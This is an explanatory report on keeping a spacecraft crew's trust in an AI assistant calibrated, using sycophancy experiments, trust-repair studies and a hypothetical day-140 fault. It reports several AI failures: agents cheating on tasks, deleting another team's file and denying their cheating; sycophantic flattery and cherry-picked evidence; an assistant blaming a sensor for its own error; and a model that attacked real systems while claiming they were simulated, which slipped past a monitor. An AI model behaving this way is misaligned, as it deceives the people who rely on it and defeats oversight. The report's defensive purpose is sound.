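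The earlier example of an assistant that gets nine of 20 new faults right shows how much wording could matter. If it gives all 20 diagnoses in the same assured tone, the crew can't use the tone to judge which are more likely to be right. Suppose instead that it says "probably" about six faults and is right on 80 percent of them. It says "possibly" about the other 14 and is right on 30 percent, so it still gets nine right on average. A crew that would be right half the time on its own would get nine right by always following the assistant and ten by always ignoring it. If the crew followed the assistant only when it said "probably", it would get nearly 12 right. The gain would be smaller if the 14 faults were also harder for the crew.

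Hedging is useful only if it matches the assistant's accuracy. A crew would soon stop noticing the word "possibly" if the assistant said it about everything. The crew also needs to know how often the assistant is right when it says "probably", which requires test results broken down by wording. None of the experiments described here changed only the confidence of the wording, so the effect on a real crew could be larger or smaller than this arithmetic suggests.

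### Explanations

Explanations can have the same problem as a confident tone. In an experiment described earlier, they showed no sign of helping people reject wrong advice. One likely reason is that many explanations only make the advice sound more plausible. "The carbon dioxide is rising because the valve has stuck" gives the crew nothing to test. They can check the advice more quickly if the assistant says, "If the valve has stuck, its motor will be drawing extra current, which you can read on the panel beside it."

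An explanation can also mislead when everything in it is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that when an AI chooses examples to fit a user's theory, even a perfectly rational user who takes them as typical becomes too certain. In the paper's experiment, people tried to find the rule behind sequences of numbers. Random sequences that obeyed the true rule included cases that people's own theories had not predicted, whereas the sycophantic AI's examples did not.

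Fault diagnosis gives an assistant many chances to sway the crew's judgement through its choice of which readings to show. Suppose the crew thinks a stuck valve and a failing sensor are equally likely. A reading from the log fits the valve theory 90 percent of the time if the valve is stuck and 60 percent of the time if the sensor is failing. If five readings chosen at random all fit, the chance of a stuck valve rises to 88 percent. But if the assistant searched the log for five readings that fit, it could have found them in either case, so the chance is still 50 percent. The crew can't tell from the readings alone how the assistant chose them, so they need to be told.

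The content of an AI's messages seems to matter more than how long people spend talking to it. Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence in conversations where the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more objective facts, but they found no link between convergence and time spent chatting. The researchers did not assign the arguments at random, so these findings are correlations. They still suggest that a crew should look for evidence against a diagnosis and be wary of an explanation that contains none.

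### Warmth, memory and company

An assistant with a machine-like manner can be just as persuasive as a warm one. Cheng and colleagues gave people the same kinds of advice in either a friendly, human-like style or a flat, mechanical one. The style did not significantly affect how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. Whether people thought the advice came from a human or an AI didn't matter either, although they trusted the supposed human more.

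This is a warning for designers who follow the astronauts and engineers interviewed earlier, most of whom preferred a neutral, logical assistant. Such a manner may spare a crew the kind of complaints that CIMON made to Alexander Gerst, but it will not protect them from flattery. Participants who considered their adviser more objective were in fact more strongly affected by its agreement. (Some may have called it objective because it agreed with them.)

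A longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues provides evidence on attachment. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had no AI or talked every other day about relationships, habits and other personal matters with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. People felt better understood by the sycophantic AI from the start, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral one. By the end, those who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

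They also became less satisfied with their contact with other people, rating it 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with others. This effect and the shift in where people wanted to seek advice were both small. The shift appeared early and then held steady, so it would not necessarily grow over a year. The study measured satisfaction with social contact, which is related to loneliness but distinct from it.

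The drop in satisfaction seemed to depend on how close the AI came to making participants feel as understood as the people in their lives did. Participants felt that humans understood them better than the AI did, by 0.56 points with the neutral AI but only 0.13 with the sycophantic one. An agreeable assistant might compare even more favourably in a habitat, where a crew member's family may take most of an hour to reply and the three people nearby may be the ones they want to complain about. It might also comfort someone with nobody else to talk to, and a three-week study of Americans with friends and family cannot show which effect would be larger.

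The AIs in this study kept no memory of a conversation after it ended. An AI that retained a year of private conversations might create a stronger attachment, and it would also have more of the user's opinions to agree with. Shapira and colleagues treat a user's view as something that can emerge gradually over many messages. If the flight engineer has blamed valves for six weeks, an assistant with those conversations in memory has a record of her view even if she words her next question neutrally.

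Using one system as both companion and technical adviser creates another problem. The participants who rated the agreeable AI as more capable had talked to it about a personal conflict, which gave them very little evidence of its capability. If crew members carry that impression over to fault diagnosis, a sympathetic conversation could make them less likely to check the AI's diagnosis with a gas meter. The commander would also find it harder to restrict a system that diagnoses faults poorly if a crewmate depends on it for company, and that crewmate might hesitate to report its mistakes.

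### How crewmates talk to each other

An assistant can also influence people who never consult it, through what its users say to them. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomised experiments on this. In the first, 97 people, mostly students, used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. Hidden instructions made it write either warmly or formally. Each person then discussed the work face to face for about five minutes with a researcher who did not know which version they had used.

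Everyone had worked on the same complaints, so some shared vocabulary was inevitable. The team therefore compared each participant's speech with text written by their own chatbot and by chatbots in the other group. Participants' utterances contained an average of 3.00 words from their own chatbot and 2.79 from the others, a small but statistically significant difference. Riedl and colleagues describe the effect as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, but based on these averages it appears to be about one extra word in every five utterances.

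The second experiment was closer to a crew's situation. Twenty teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a video call, working out the hidden rules that made treasure chests "cursed". At fixed times, they heard recorded messages from a voice that the researchers introduced as an AI assistant. The messages were helpful or unhelpful, and the voice sounded human or robotic. The researchers tracked whether the teams adopted the assistant's names for things.

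After the assistant used a term for one of the puzzle's main ideas, the teams' use of that term rose by an average of 6 percentage points more than it otherwise would have. The increase was 15 points when the voice sounded human and gave helpful hints, about 6 when it was robotic and helpful, and close to zero when it was robotic and unhelpful. Teams with an unhelpful assistant still picked up its words for minor items, such as the gems. A human-sounding voice therefore helped spread the assistant's language, although the warm writing style tested by Cheng and colleagues made no difference to people's judgements.

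Riedl and colleagues also report effects on what the teams paid attention to, their shared understanding of the task, and their cohesion, but the evidence for these effects is weaker than the evidence on language. Only five teams used each version of the assistant. Every team had an assistant, so the study cannot show what would happen without one. Most participants did not think the assistant was very capable, which suggests that it can shape a conversation without earning much trust, and a trust questionnaire would miss that kind of influence.

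For a crew, the name of a fault may matter most. If the assistant announces a "valve fault", all four members may soon be using that term, and they could stop discussing a failing sensor as a possible cause without having ruled it out. "Carbon dioxide alarm" would leave the cause open. Shared wording also makes the crew's agreement less informative, because four people who describe a problem in the assistant's terms may not have formed their opinions independently. This is an inference, since neither experiment tested whether borrowed words led to worse decisions.

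### Reports of finished work

Assistants can also carry out jobs and then report that they have finished, and those reports need their own checks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents (models that do jobs by themselves using software tools) cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates varied widely among these three Google models, so planners need results for the exact model they intend to send.

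Cheating includes tampering with whatever scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. In a habitat, an assistant told to bring a carbon dioxide reading back within its limits might widen the limits, so the display would look normal whatever the air was like.

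Asking the assistant whether it did the job properly is a weak check. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated without being prompted to, and most would not admit it when asked. The institute found the cheating by having another AI read the full record of each model's reasoning and actions. It treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because the monitoring AI may have missed some cases.

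An AI teammate's good record on advice is little evidence that its reports of finished work are true. The crew has a natural chance to check advice before acting on it, but people usually stop paying attention to a job once it is reported done. The system that did the work also wrote the report, so the report is not an independent check.

How far a crew can trust an assistant's reports of success depends on how often it admits failure. Suppose it does 90 of 100 jobs properly. If it admits all ten failures, every report of success is true, but if it admits none, one in ten is false. The crew then receives 100 reports of success instead of 90, so the less honest assistant looks better until somebody inspects the work.

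If the crew delegated one job a day for 378 days, an agent that cheated 0.8 percent of the time would cheat about three times, and one that cheated 18.6 percent of the time would cheat about 70 times. The real numbers could be lower, because everyday jobs may offer fewer tempting shortcuts than the test scenarios. The crew can verify a job with little effort by measuring the result with something the assistant does not control, such as the hand-held gas meter after a sensor repair. They should also look for side effects. The agent that deleted the other team's file did free up the space, so measuring the space alone would not have revealed the deletion.

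### Disagreement, doubt and asking first

People may undervalue an assistant that argues with them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. But lower ratings need not stop people from using a franker assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people exchanged about as many messages with the objective assistant as with the strongly sycophantic one. Those discussions were short, though, and a crew member who got an unwelcome answer every week might eventually stop asking.

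An agreeable assistant's objections are stronger evidence than its agreement. Suppose a crew thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a valve is stuck, and its assistant agrees with 90 percent of correct theories and 60 percent of wrong ones. If the assistant agrees, the chance rises only to 60 percent, but if it disagrees, the chance falls to 20 percent. Now suppose the crew describes the symptoms without mentioning the valve, and the assistant names the valve in 90 percent of cases where it is stuck and 10 percent of cases where it is not. If it names the valve, the chance rises to 90 percent.

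This complicates the common advice that an assistant should ask for the crew's view before giving its own. Committing to an answer first may make people think harder, and this may matter most for those with no view of their own, who seemed the most open to suggestion in the isolation experiments. But typing that answer into the assistant also gives it a view to agree with. Crew members can avoid this by writing their diagnosis on paper and giving the assistant only the symptoms. If the assistant has stored six weeks of complaints about valves, they may also need to start a new session without that history.

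## Preparing the crew and keeping trust calibrated during the mission

This procedure has twelve steps, six before departure and six during the mission. Nobody seems to have tested it as a whole with an isolated crew. The evidence for individual steps comes mostly from airline training and short experiments with robots and chatbots, so planners should watch for signs that a step isn't working.

### 1. Decide what the assistant may do

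For each task, planners choose whether the assistant may act alone, only give advice, or stay out. NASA's *From Space to Street*, a set of slides on lessons from deep-space missions, favours automating as much as is safe and using the crew as flexible problem solvers. Slides from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, call for a human override that is always available and final. These principles are compatible, but neither specifies what an assistant may do to a particular air cleaner. To decide that, planners could sensibly start with task analysis and human error analysis, which NASA (2026) lists among the engineering processes in its current human-system standard.

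The result should be a written set of rules. Shively, Lachter and colleagues call such rules "working agreements" in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* and suggest making them conditional. The Mars crew's agreement might let the assistant raise the air cleaner's fan speed without asking, require a person's approval before it shuts the unit down, and forbid it from changing an alarm limit. The last rule guards against an assistant that makes a bad reading look acceptable by widening the limits.

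The agreement also has to cover a crew member who can't or won't cooperate. For *Future Astronaut-Agent Medical Collaboration Opportunities for Long-Duration Human Spaceflight*, Wojdecka, Balint and Platt (2025) interviewed 25 specialists and ran workshops where participants acted out medical problems on a Mars mission. In one scenario, a badly sleep-deprived astronaut hid the symptoms and refused to discuss them, so the assistant alerted the medical officer and the ground. Wojdecka and colleagues recommend that crews agree on such escalation rules during training. They also expect the assistant to take on more when the medical officer is incapacitated, which is hard to reconcile with a human always having the final say. Naming a second and third person to take over would make that conflict rarer.

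If the commander approves 30 requests a day, each within seconds, the assistant is in practice acting alone. Planners should let it do harmless tasks without approval so that the commander gives the remaining requests some attention.

### 2. Design what the assistant shows

An assistant can show an answer alone, an answer with its confidence, or an answer with evidence and a way to test it. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 online participants saw a simulated AI identify shapes or animals, some familiar and some obscure. They had no way to test its answers, and when they judged whether it was right about the obscure ones, they were correct about half the time, no better than guessing.

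Making the assistant more transparent is not enough to calibrate trust. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 69 studies in which trust in robots correlated with transparency (r = 0.45), though less than with reliability (r = 0.60). But a display that raises trust in right and wrong advice alike does not improve calibration. Planners should choose between displays by counting how often people using each one accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

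For a new fault, the display should give the diagnosis, how often the assistant has been right when it used the same wording, the readings that fit, and those that don't. It should name one check that uses an instrument the assistant does not control. Wojdecka and colleagues suggest showing visually how likely and how serious each possibility is, and showing only the most essential information in an emergency. The independent check should stay on the display even then, because a hurried crew is likely to skip it. If records show that the crew rarely does the suggested checks, the checks are probably too slow or the screen too crowded.

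### 3. Decide when the crew judges first

The crew could write down its own diagnosis before it sees the assistant's, either every time, only for certain tasks, or never. There is limited direct evidence that writing it down first improves decisions. Pareek and colleagues withheld the AI's answer for three seconds so that people could form their own view, citing earlier research that a delay can encourage critical thinking, but they did not test the effect of the delay. Writing down a diagnosis first does provide the initial answers needed to measure reliance.

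If all four members spend ten minutes writing down a diagnosis, that takes 40 minutes of crew time. The assistant is wrong about 55 percent of new faults, and acting on a wrong diagnosis loses 100 hours. Under the checking rule, writing down diagnoses for new faults is therefore worth the time if it helps the crew catch one more of every 80 wrong diagnoses. The assistant is wrong about only 10 percent of familiar faults, so for those the crew would have to catch about one more in 15. It would never be worth the time for finding a procedure, where a mistake might waste an hour.

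A sensible policy is therefore for crew members to record their own judgment on paper before seeing the assistant's when they face a new fault or a serious medical decision. They should give the assistant only the symptoms. At one new fault a fortnight, this would take 18 hours of crew time over a 378-day mission. In an emergency, they should put on masks or move to safety before writing anything.

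The practice has stopped working if people fill in their "first" answer after reading the advice, and timestamps would show whether they do. If all four answers are identical every time, the crew may have talked beforehand.

### 4. Train with wrong advice and with silence

Airlines learned that lectures are a poor way to change how crews behave. Crew resource management (CRM) teaches crews to use all the people, information and equipment available to them. Shively and colleagues report that many early CRM courses borrowed material on personality and leadership from business schools. Pilots disliked these courses, and any effect in the cockpit was hard to measure. Airlines later moved towards specific behaviours that crews could practise and instructors could assess in full simulated flights.

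Crews should also practise with an assistant that makes mistakes. Ideally, its wrong advice should be plausible and taken from ground tests of the exact model the crew will use on the mission. As with planted tests, trainers should mix in advice that is surprising but correct.

Crews need separate exercises for problems that the automation fails to report. In Skitka's experiment, training about automation errors reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but did not reduce how often they missed unannounced events. An instructor could freeze a sensor at a normal value while the simulated air gets worse, and time how long the crew takes to notice. The remedy is to check readings on a schedule rather than to try to be more vigilant. If someone reads the hand-held meter every 12 hours, a fault that the meter can detect will go unnoticed for six hours on average and 12 at most. Reading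 it every four hours reduces the average to two hours and the maximum to four.

After the exercises, trainers should show the crew the assistant's full test record for each task, because a course full of failures makes any assistant look less reliable than it is. They should also reserve some kinds of failure for the final test. If the crew catches every error it has practised but misses the new kinds, it has not learned to detect the assistant's errors in general.

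### 5. Give someone the job of challenging the advice

CRM grew out of airline accidents in the 1970s in which the aircraft could have landed safely but the crew worked badly together. Shively and colleagues cite one airliner that ran out of fuel and another that crashed while its crew was distracted by a faulty landing-gear indicator. CRM teaches junior members to speak up and captains to listen, with the motto "what is right, not who is right". In one routine, a pilot announces an action before taking it, a colleague confirms that it is correct, and both watch the result.

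Shively and colleagues propose extending crew resource management to automation but have not tested the idea. In Skitka's study, pairs caught no more errors than individuals, which suggests that a second person's presence is not enough. A challenger therefore needs a specific task. Before the crew acts on a diagnosis, the challenger could name one other cause that fits the symptoms and take one reading that would distinguish the two.

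Rotating the role of sceptic helps because crewmates may stop listening to a permanent one, much as people in *You, Me, and the AI* were less influenced by teammates they trusted less. If the role changes with each new fault, everyone will hold it six or seven times in a 378-day mission. The commander should take a turn too, which would make objecting seem normal. The role should always go to someone who didn't suggest the diagnosis being challenged.

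The assistant could also do some of this work. Shively and colleagues describe a "scratch pad" where a pilot enters a plan and the automation predicts its risk and fuel use. This suits calculations, but a language model that tends to agree with its user may approve any diagnosis the crew enters.

If the challenger questions ten decisions in a row without changing any, and some of them turn out badly, the role has become a formality. The commander can ask the challenger for an instrument reading before asking for an opinion.

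### 6. Rehearse in an analog mission

Rehearsal shows whether the first five steps work together when people are busy and cut off. It should include a communications blackout, a plausible wrong diagnosis, a sensor that stops reporting, a new software version and a day with the assistant switched off. Laboratory results for Daphne-AT did not fully carry over to its HERA trial, which is a good reason to rehearse in a realistic habitat. A rehearsal that leads to no changes in the working agreement was probably too easy.

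The assistant, like the volunteers, may behave differently in a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, reported that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during four sets of security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

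These models were attempting cyberattacks without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But the case shows that how an assistant behaves in a simulation may not predict how it behaves on a mission. An assistant with months of exercises in its memory might also mistake a real alarm for another exercise, though nobody has tested this.

Some precautions take little effort. Planners can run exercises on a separate copy of the assistant whose memory never reaches the mission copy, and search the assistant's records for statements that it believes it is being tested. Simulated and real equipment should have separate connections, so that safety does not depend on the assistant telling them apart. Starting a fresh session may also help when the assistant doubts that readings are real. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs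 without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

### 7. Log advice, decisions and outcomes

For each important decision, the log should record the software version, everyone's first answer, the assistant's exact words, the checks and instruments used, who decided, and what turned out to be the cause. Software can capture the advice and the times, so the crew has to write only a few lines.

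Crews are most likely to leave the outcome out of the log, and a log that records only some outcomes can be worse than none. Suppose the assistant has diagnosed 20 faults and got 12 right. The crew investigates all eight failures because the equipment still doesn't work, but confirms the cause in only four of the 12 successes. The assistant then appears to be right in four of 12 confirmed cases, or 33 percent, when its true accuracy is 60 percent. Counting every repair that seemed to work as a correct diagnosis would instead overstate its accuracy. The crew can avoid both errors by choosing some of those repairs at random and testing the parts they removed.

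A rising number of log entries with blank outcomes is an early warning. So is a log that contains only the assistant's mistakes, because the crew then has no record of the good advice it ignored.

### 8. Run planted tests, but protect the assistant's record

Real emergencies are too rare to teach a crew how far to trust an assistant. NASA (2022) counted 362 anomalies on the Apollo flights, 35 of which needed urgent diagnosis, or about three per mission. If an assistant were wrong about one urgent fault in ten, a crew with three such faults would have only a 27 percent chance of getting any wrong advice. A longer mission would bring more faults, but probably still too few to judge the assistant by.

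Planted tests fill this gap but can reduce trust. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, people were less likely to accept the AI's answer about an obscure item if it had just got a familiar one wrong. The odds of agreement were about 1.6 times higher after a correct answer than after a mistake. At that ratio, someone who would accept 70 percent of answers after a correct one would accept 59 percent after a mistake. A planted error in a simple task could therefore make a crew more doubtful of the AI on harder tasks.

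Planted errors can also make the assistant look worse than it is. If an assistant is right on 90 percent of 27 real faults, and ten of 27 planted cases contain wrong advice, a crew that forgets which cases were planted would put its error rate at about 24 percent instead of 10. The crew should therefore learn which advice was planted as soon as each exercise ends, and the log should exclude those cases from the assistant's record.

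Planners should never plant a false all-clear on a working life-support display, or a false toxic gas alarm, which might lead people to dismiss a real one later. If someone responds to a real warning by asking whether it is a test, the exercises have become dangerous and should stop until the crew can tell tests from real warnings. It may also be wise to run fewer tests if the crew starts rejecting more correct advice after each one.

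### 9. Use the ground as a delayed auditor

NASA's slides assign everything that isn't urgent to the ground team, so that team is well suited to auditing decisions. It can find patterns in past decisions, but it can't stop a bad one that the crew has to make within minutes.

Anthropic's incidents are another reason for the auditors to start from the raw readings rather than the assistant's explanation. One of the company's automated monitors, which read the models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Human engineers may be harder to persuade, but a fluent explanation could still lead them to the wrong cause.

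With limited bandwidth, the ground team could review every new fault, every rejected recommendation and a random sample of routine answers. If the assistant gets 5 percent of its procedure lookups wrong and the team checks ten of them at random each month, the team has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one error in the first month and about an 80 percent chance within three months.

The log should reach the ground automatically, because crews in long simulations reported less and less. To keep people from seeing the audit as surveillance, planners should leave private conversations out of it and send findings about the assistant to the whole crew. Wojdecka and colleagues recommend a similar separation between personal and shared health information. The audit needs changing if the findings arrive too late for anyone to remember the case, or if the auditors never disagree with the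 assistant.

### 10. Respond to a failure

After a machine makes a mistake, good calibration may mean leaving the crew's trust in it lower. Most research on "trust repair" is instead about how the machine can win that trust back.

The experiment by Pareek and colleagues shows the difference. The AI was right 80 percent of the time in the first ten trials, 20 percent in the next ten, and 80 percent in the last ten. Before the last ten, each group saw an apology, a denial, a promise to do better, a notice that the developers had updated the model, or no message. The update notice raised trust above its starting level and left it about 0.7 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than in the group that saw no message. The apology ranked second and the denial last. The AI was equally accurate in every group, so the differences in trust came entirely from the message. The AI had improved by then,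 so trusting it more was reasonable, but the notice might have raised trust just as much if it hadn't.

Messages meant to repair trust also become less effective as mistakes accumulate. In an experiment with 240 people reported by the University of Michigan, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that breaking a promise lowers trust more than failing after a simpler message. There is little reason to use denial. Harris (2023) found in *Alexa, how can I trust you again?* that it made an AI's fault seem more permanent, though her follow-up with live teams was too small to be conclusive.

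Explanations look more useful. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites findings that specific explanations work better than generic ones and that adding an apology helps. TU Dortmund reports a 261-person experiment in which technical explanations restored trust about as well as human-like responses such as apologies, but participants who got technical explanations went on using the system more. More use helps a crew only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study in which blaming outside factors restored more trust than any other explanation. An assistant that has learned to please people might therefore be too quick to blame an outside factor such as a sensor.

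It seems best for an AI teammate to admit its mistakes early. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built LEGO cars with help from a language model. They trusted it more if it told them about its mistakes, and doing so early tended to work better. An early warning also gives a crew more time to undo a faulty repair.

These messages don't limit the harm from the next mistake. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an experimental study of construction-style tasks, recommends that a robot automatically ask for confirmation or switch to a safer fallback after repeated errors. A crew could set a similar trigger for each task. People may not make such changes on their own. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, only about 15 percent of responses to an invented answer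 mentioned using the AI differently in the future.

| Response | When it suits a crew | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | One line, alongside an explanation | Trust recovers although nothing else has changed |
| Explanation | When the crew or the ground can test the stated cause | The same error returns, or each explanation blames a sensor |
| Restricted use | When the fault affects tasks that the crew can identify | People also stop using it for tasks it does well, or nobody reviews the restriction |
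| Shutdown | When the crew can't confine the fault, or the assistant has falsely reported finished work | Workload climbs and nobody has set conditions for a restart |

Shutting down the assistant is safe only if the crew can manage without it. It also adds about 13 hours of work a month if each of 80 monthly lookups saves ten minutes. After a wrong diagnosis, restricting the assistant's use is usually a better first response than shutting it down, because the crew can keep collecting evidence while acting on less of its advice.

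### 11. Control model updates

Planners can freeze the model for the whole mission, accept every update, or test each one and let the crew decide when to install it. Freezing the model means the crew's experience with it stays relevant, but its faults also remain. Automatic updates could change the assistant during a repair. Testing each update first takes more work but seems the best choice for a long mission.

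Ground controllers should run the old and new versions of the AI on the same cases, including all the confirmed faults in the crew's log, and compare the results case by case, because a better total can hide new errors. Suppose the old version gets 160 of 200 cases right and the new one gets 170. The new version may have corrected 25 errors and introduced 15. If those 15 all concern the air system, the crew should keep using the old version for air faults or delay the update.

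The ground should announce a new version with its results for each task and a list of what got worse, because in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues a bare update notice raised trust so much. The crew should then start a new record for that version and return to its earlier level of checking. It should also keep the old version on board and practise switching back to it.

Asking the AI the same ten questions every week could reveal unannounced changes to it. A language model's wording can vary by chance, so the crew should look for changed conclusions and repeat the question before worrying. If crew members don't know which version they are using, the process for controlling updates has already failed.

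### 12. Keep the skills to work without the assistant

NASA warns that crews with less ground support than they have today may be unable to respond adequately to unanticipated critical malfunctions. An AI assistant is meant to reduce that risk, but it could increase it if the crew forgets how to work without the assistant. NASA still seems to want people in charge, since it has asked companies about onboard AI that would support crew-led diagnosis (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions*).

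Wojdecka and colleagues note that unused skills fade and suggest that the assistant could run refresher training. This is convenient, but the crew would learn the assistant's mistakes along with its knowledge. Critical procedures, dosing tables and wiring diagrams should also exist on paper or on a device that works without the assistant.

One day a month without the assistant would give a crew about 12 practice days in a 378-day mission. Nobody knows whether that is enough, so the crew should track its performance. On each practice day, one crew member could do a critical task, such as restarting the air cleaner by hand, while another times it. If the task takes longer each month, or only the flight engineer can do it, the crew needs more practice. Crew members should take turns, since the flight engineer may be ill or injured when the task has to be done.

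### A wrong diagnosis on day 140

This hypothetical case shows how the steps fit together. The crew of four is using the assistant under the rules above when carbon dioxide starts to rise. Signals to Earth again take 22 minutes each way.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 09:10 | Wall sensor reads 5,200 parts per million, up from 2,600 at midnight |
| 09:15 | First answers on paper: commander and flight engineer, stuck valve; medical officer, bad sensor; science officer, weak fan |
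| 09:20 | Assistant: "Probably a stuck valve." Suggested check: the valve motor's current |
| 09:30 | Science officer, as challenger, suggests the fan and reads 5,100 on the hand-held meter |
| 09:40 | Crew moves to another module and sends raw readings to the ground |
| 09:50 | Commander decides to replace the valve. Nobody has read the motor's current |
| 10:34 | Ground asks for the valve and fan currents before any repair. The air cleaner is already in pieces |
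| 12:10 | New valve fitted, air cleaner restarted |
| 13:00 | Hand-held meter reads 5,900 |
| 15:20 | Flight engineer measures the fan's current, finds a worn bearing and replaces it |
| 18:00 | Hand-held meter reads 3,100 and falling |

The crew used an independent check and still followed wrong advice. The meter showed that the carbon dioxide buildup was real, which ruled out a sensor fault. But it could not distinguish a stuck valve from a weak fan, because either would let the gas build up. The commander took the reading as support for the stuck-valve diagnosis. The crew was also safe in another module by 09:40, so it could have waited for the ground's reply.

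That afternoon, the assistant apologises and blames the wall sensor. The crew rejects this explanation because the meter had agreed with the sensor. The next day, two engineers on the ground who have not seen the assistant's diagnosis work through the raw readings. They find that the flight engineer had moved the fan to another circuit on day 118 and nobody had updated the drawings, so the assistant had been mistaking a heater's current for the fan's.

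This was the tenth new fault of the mission, and the assistant had diagnosed seven of the first nine correctly. With a uniform prior, its estimated accuracy falls from 73 to 67 percent. That is a small change, and it gives no reason to stop asking for diagnoses. The rules of use need more revision than the crew's opinion of the assistant:

1. Until the ground has corrected the drawings and rerun the day 140 readings, the assistant may suggest causes of air-system faults but may not recommend a repair.
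2. Before anyone opens a unit, the challenger must log a reading that would differ between the two most likely causes.
3. If the crew is safe and can stay safe, it waits for the ground's first reply before using its only spare.
4. Whoever changes the equipment updates the drawings the same day, and a second person compares them with the hardware.
5. The ground reviews all advice since day 118 that depended on the old drawings.
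6. Lookups and scheduling continue as before, except that the crew checks any wiring diagram against the equipment.

The flight engineer also tests the old valve on the bench. It moves freely, so it goes back into the locker as the spare. The crew sets a review for day 168. They will lift the first rule then if the assistant has identified the fan in the rerun and done well on other air-system faults that the ground team held back for testing.
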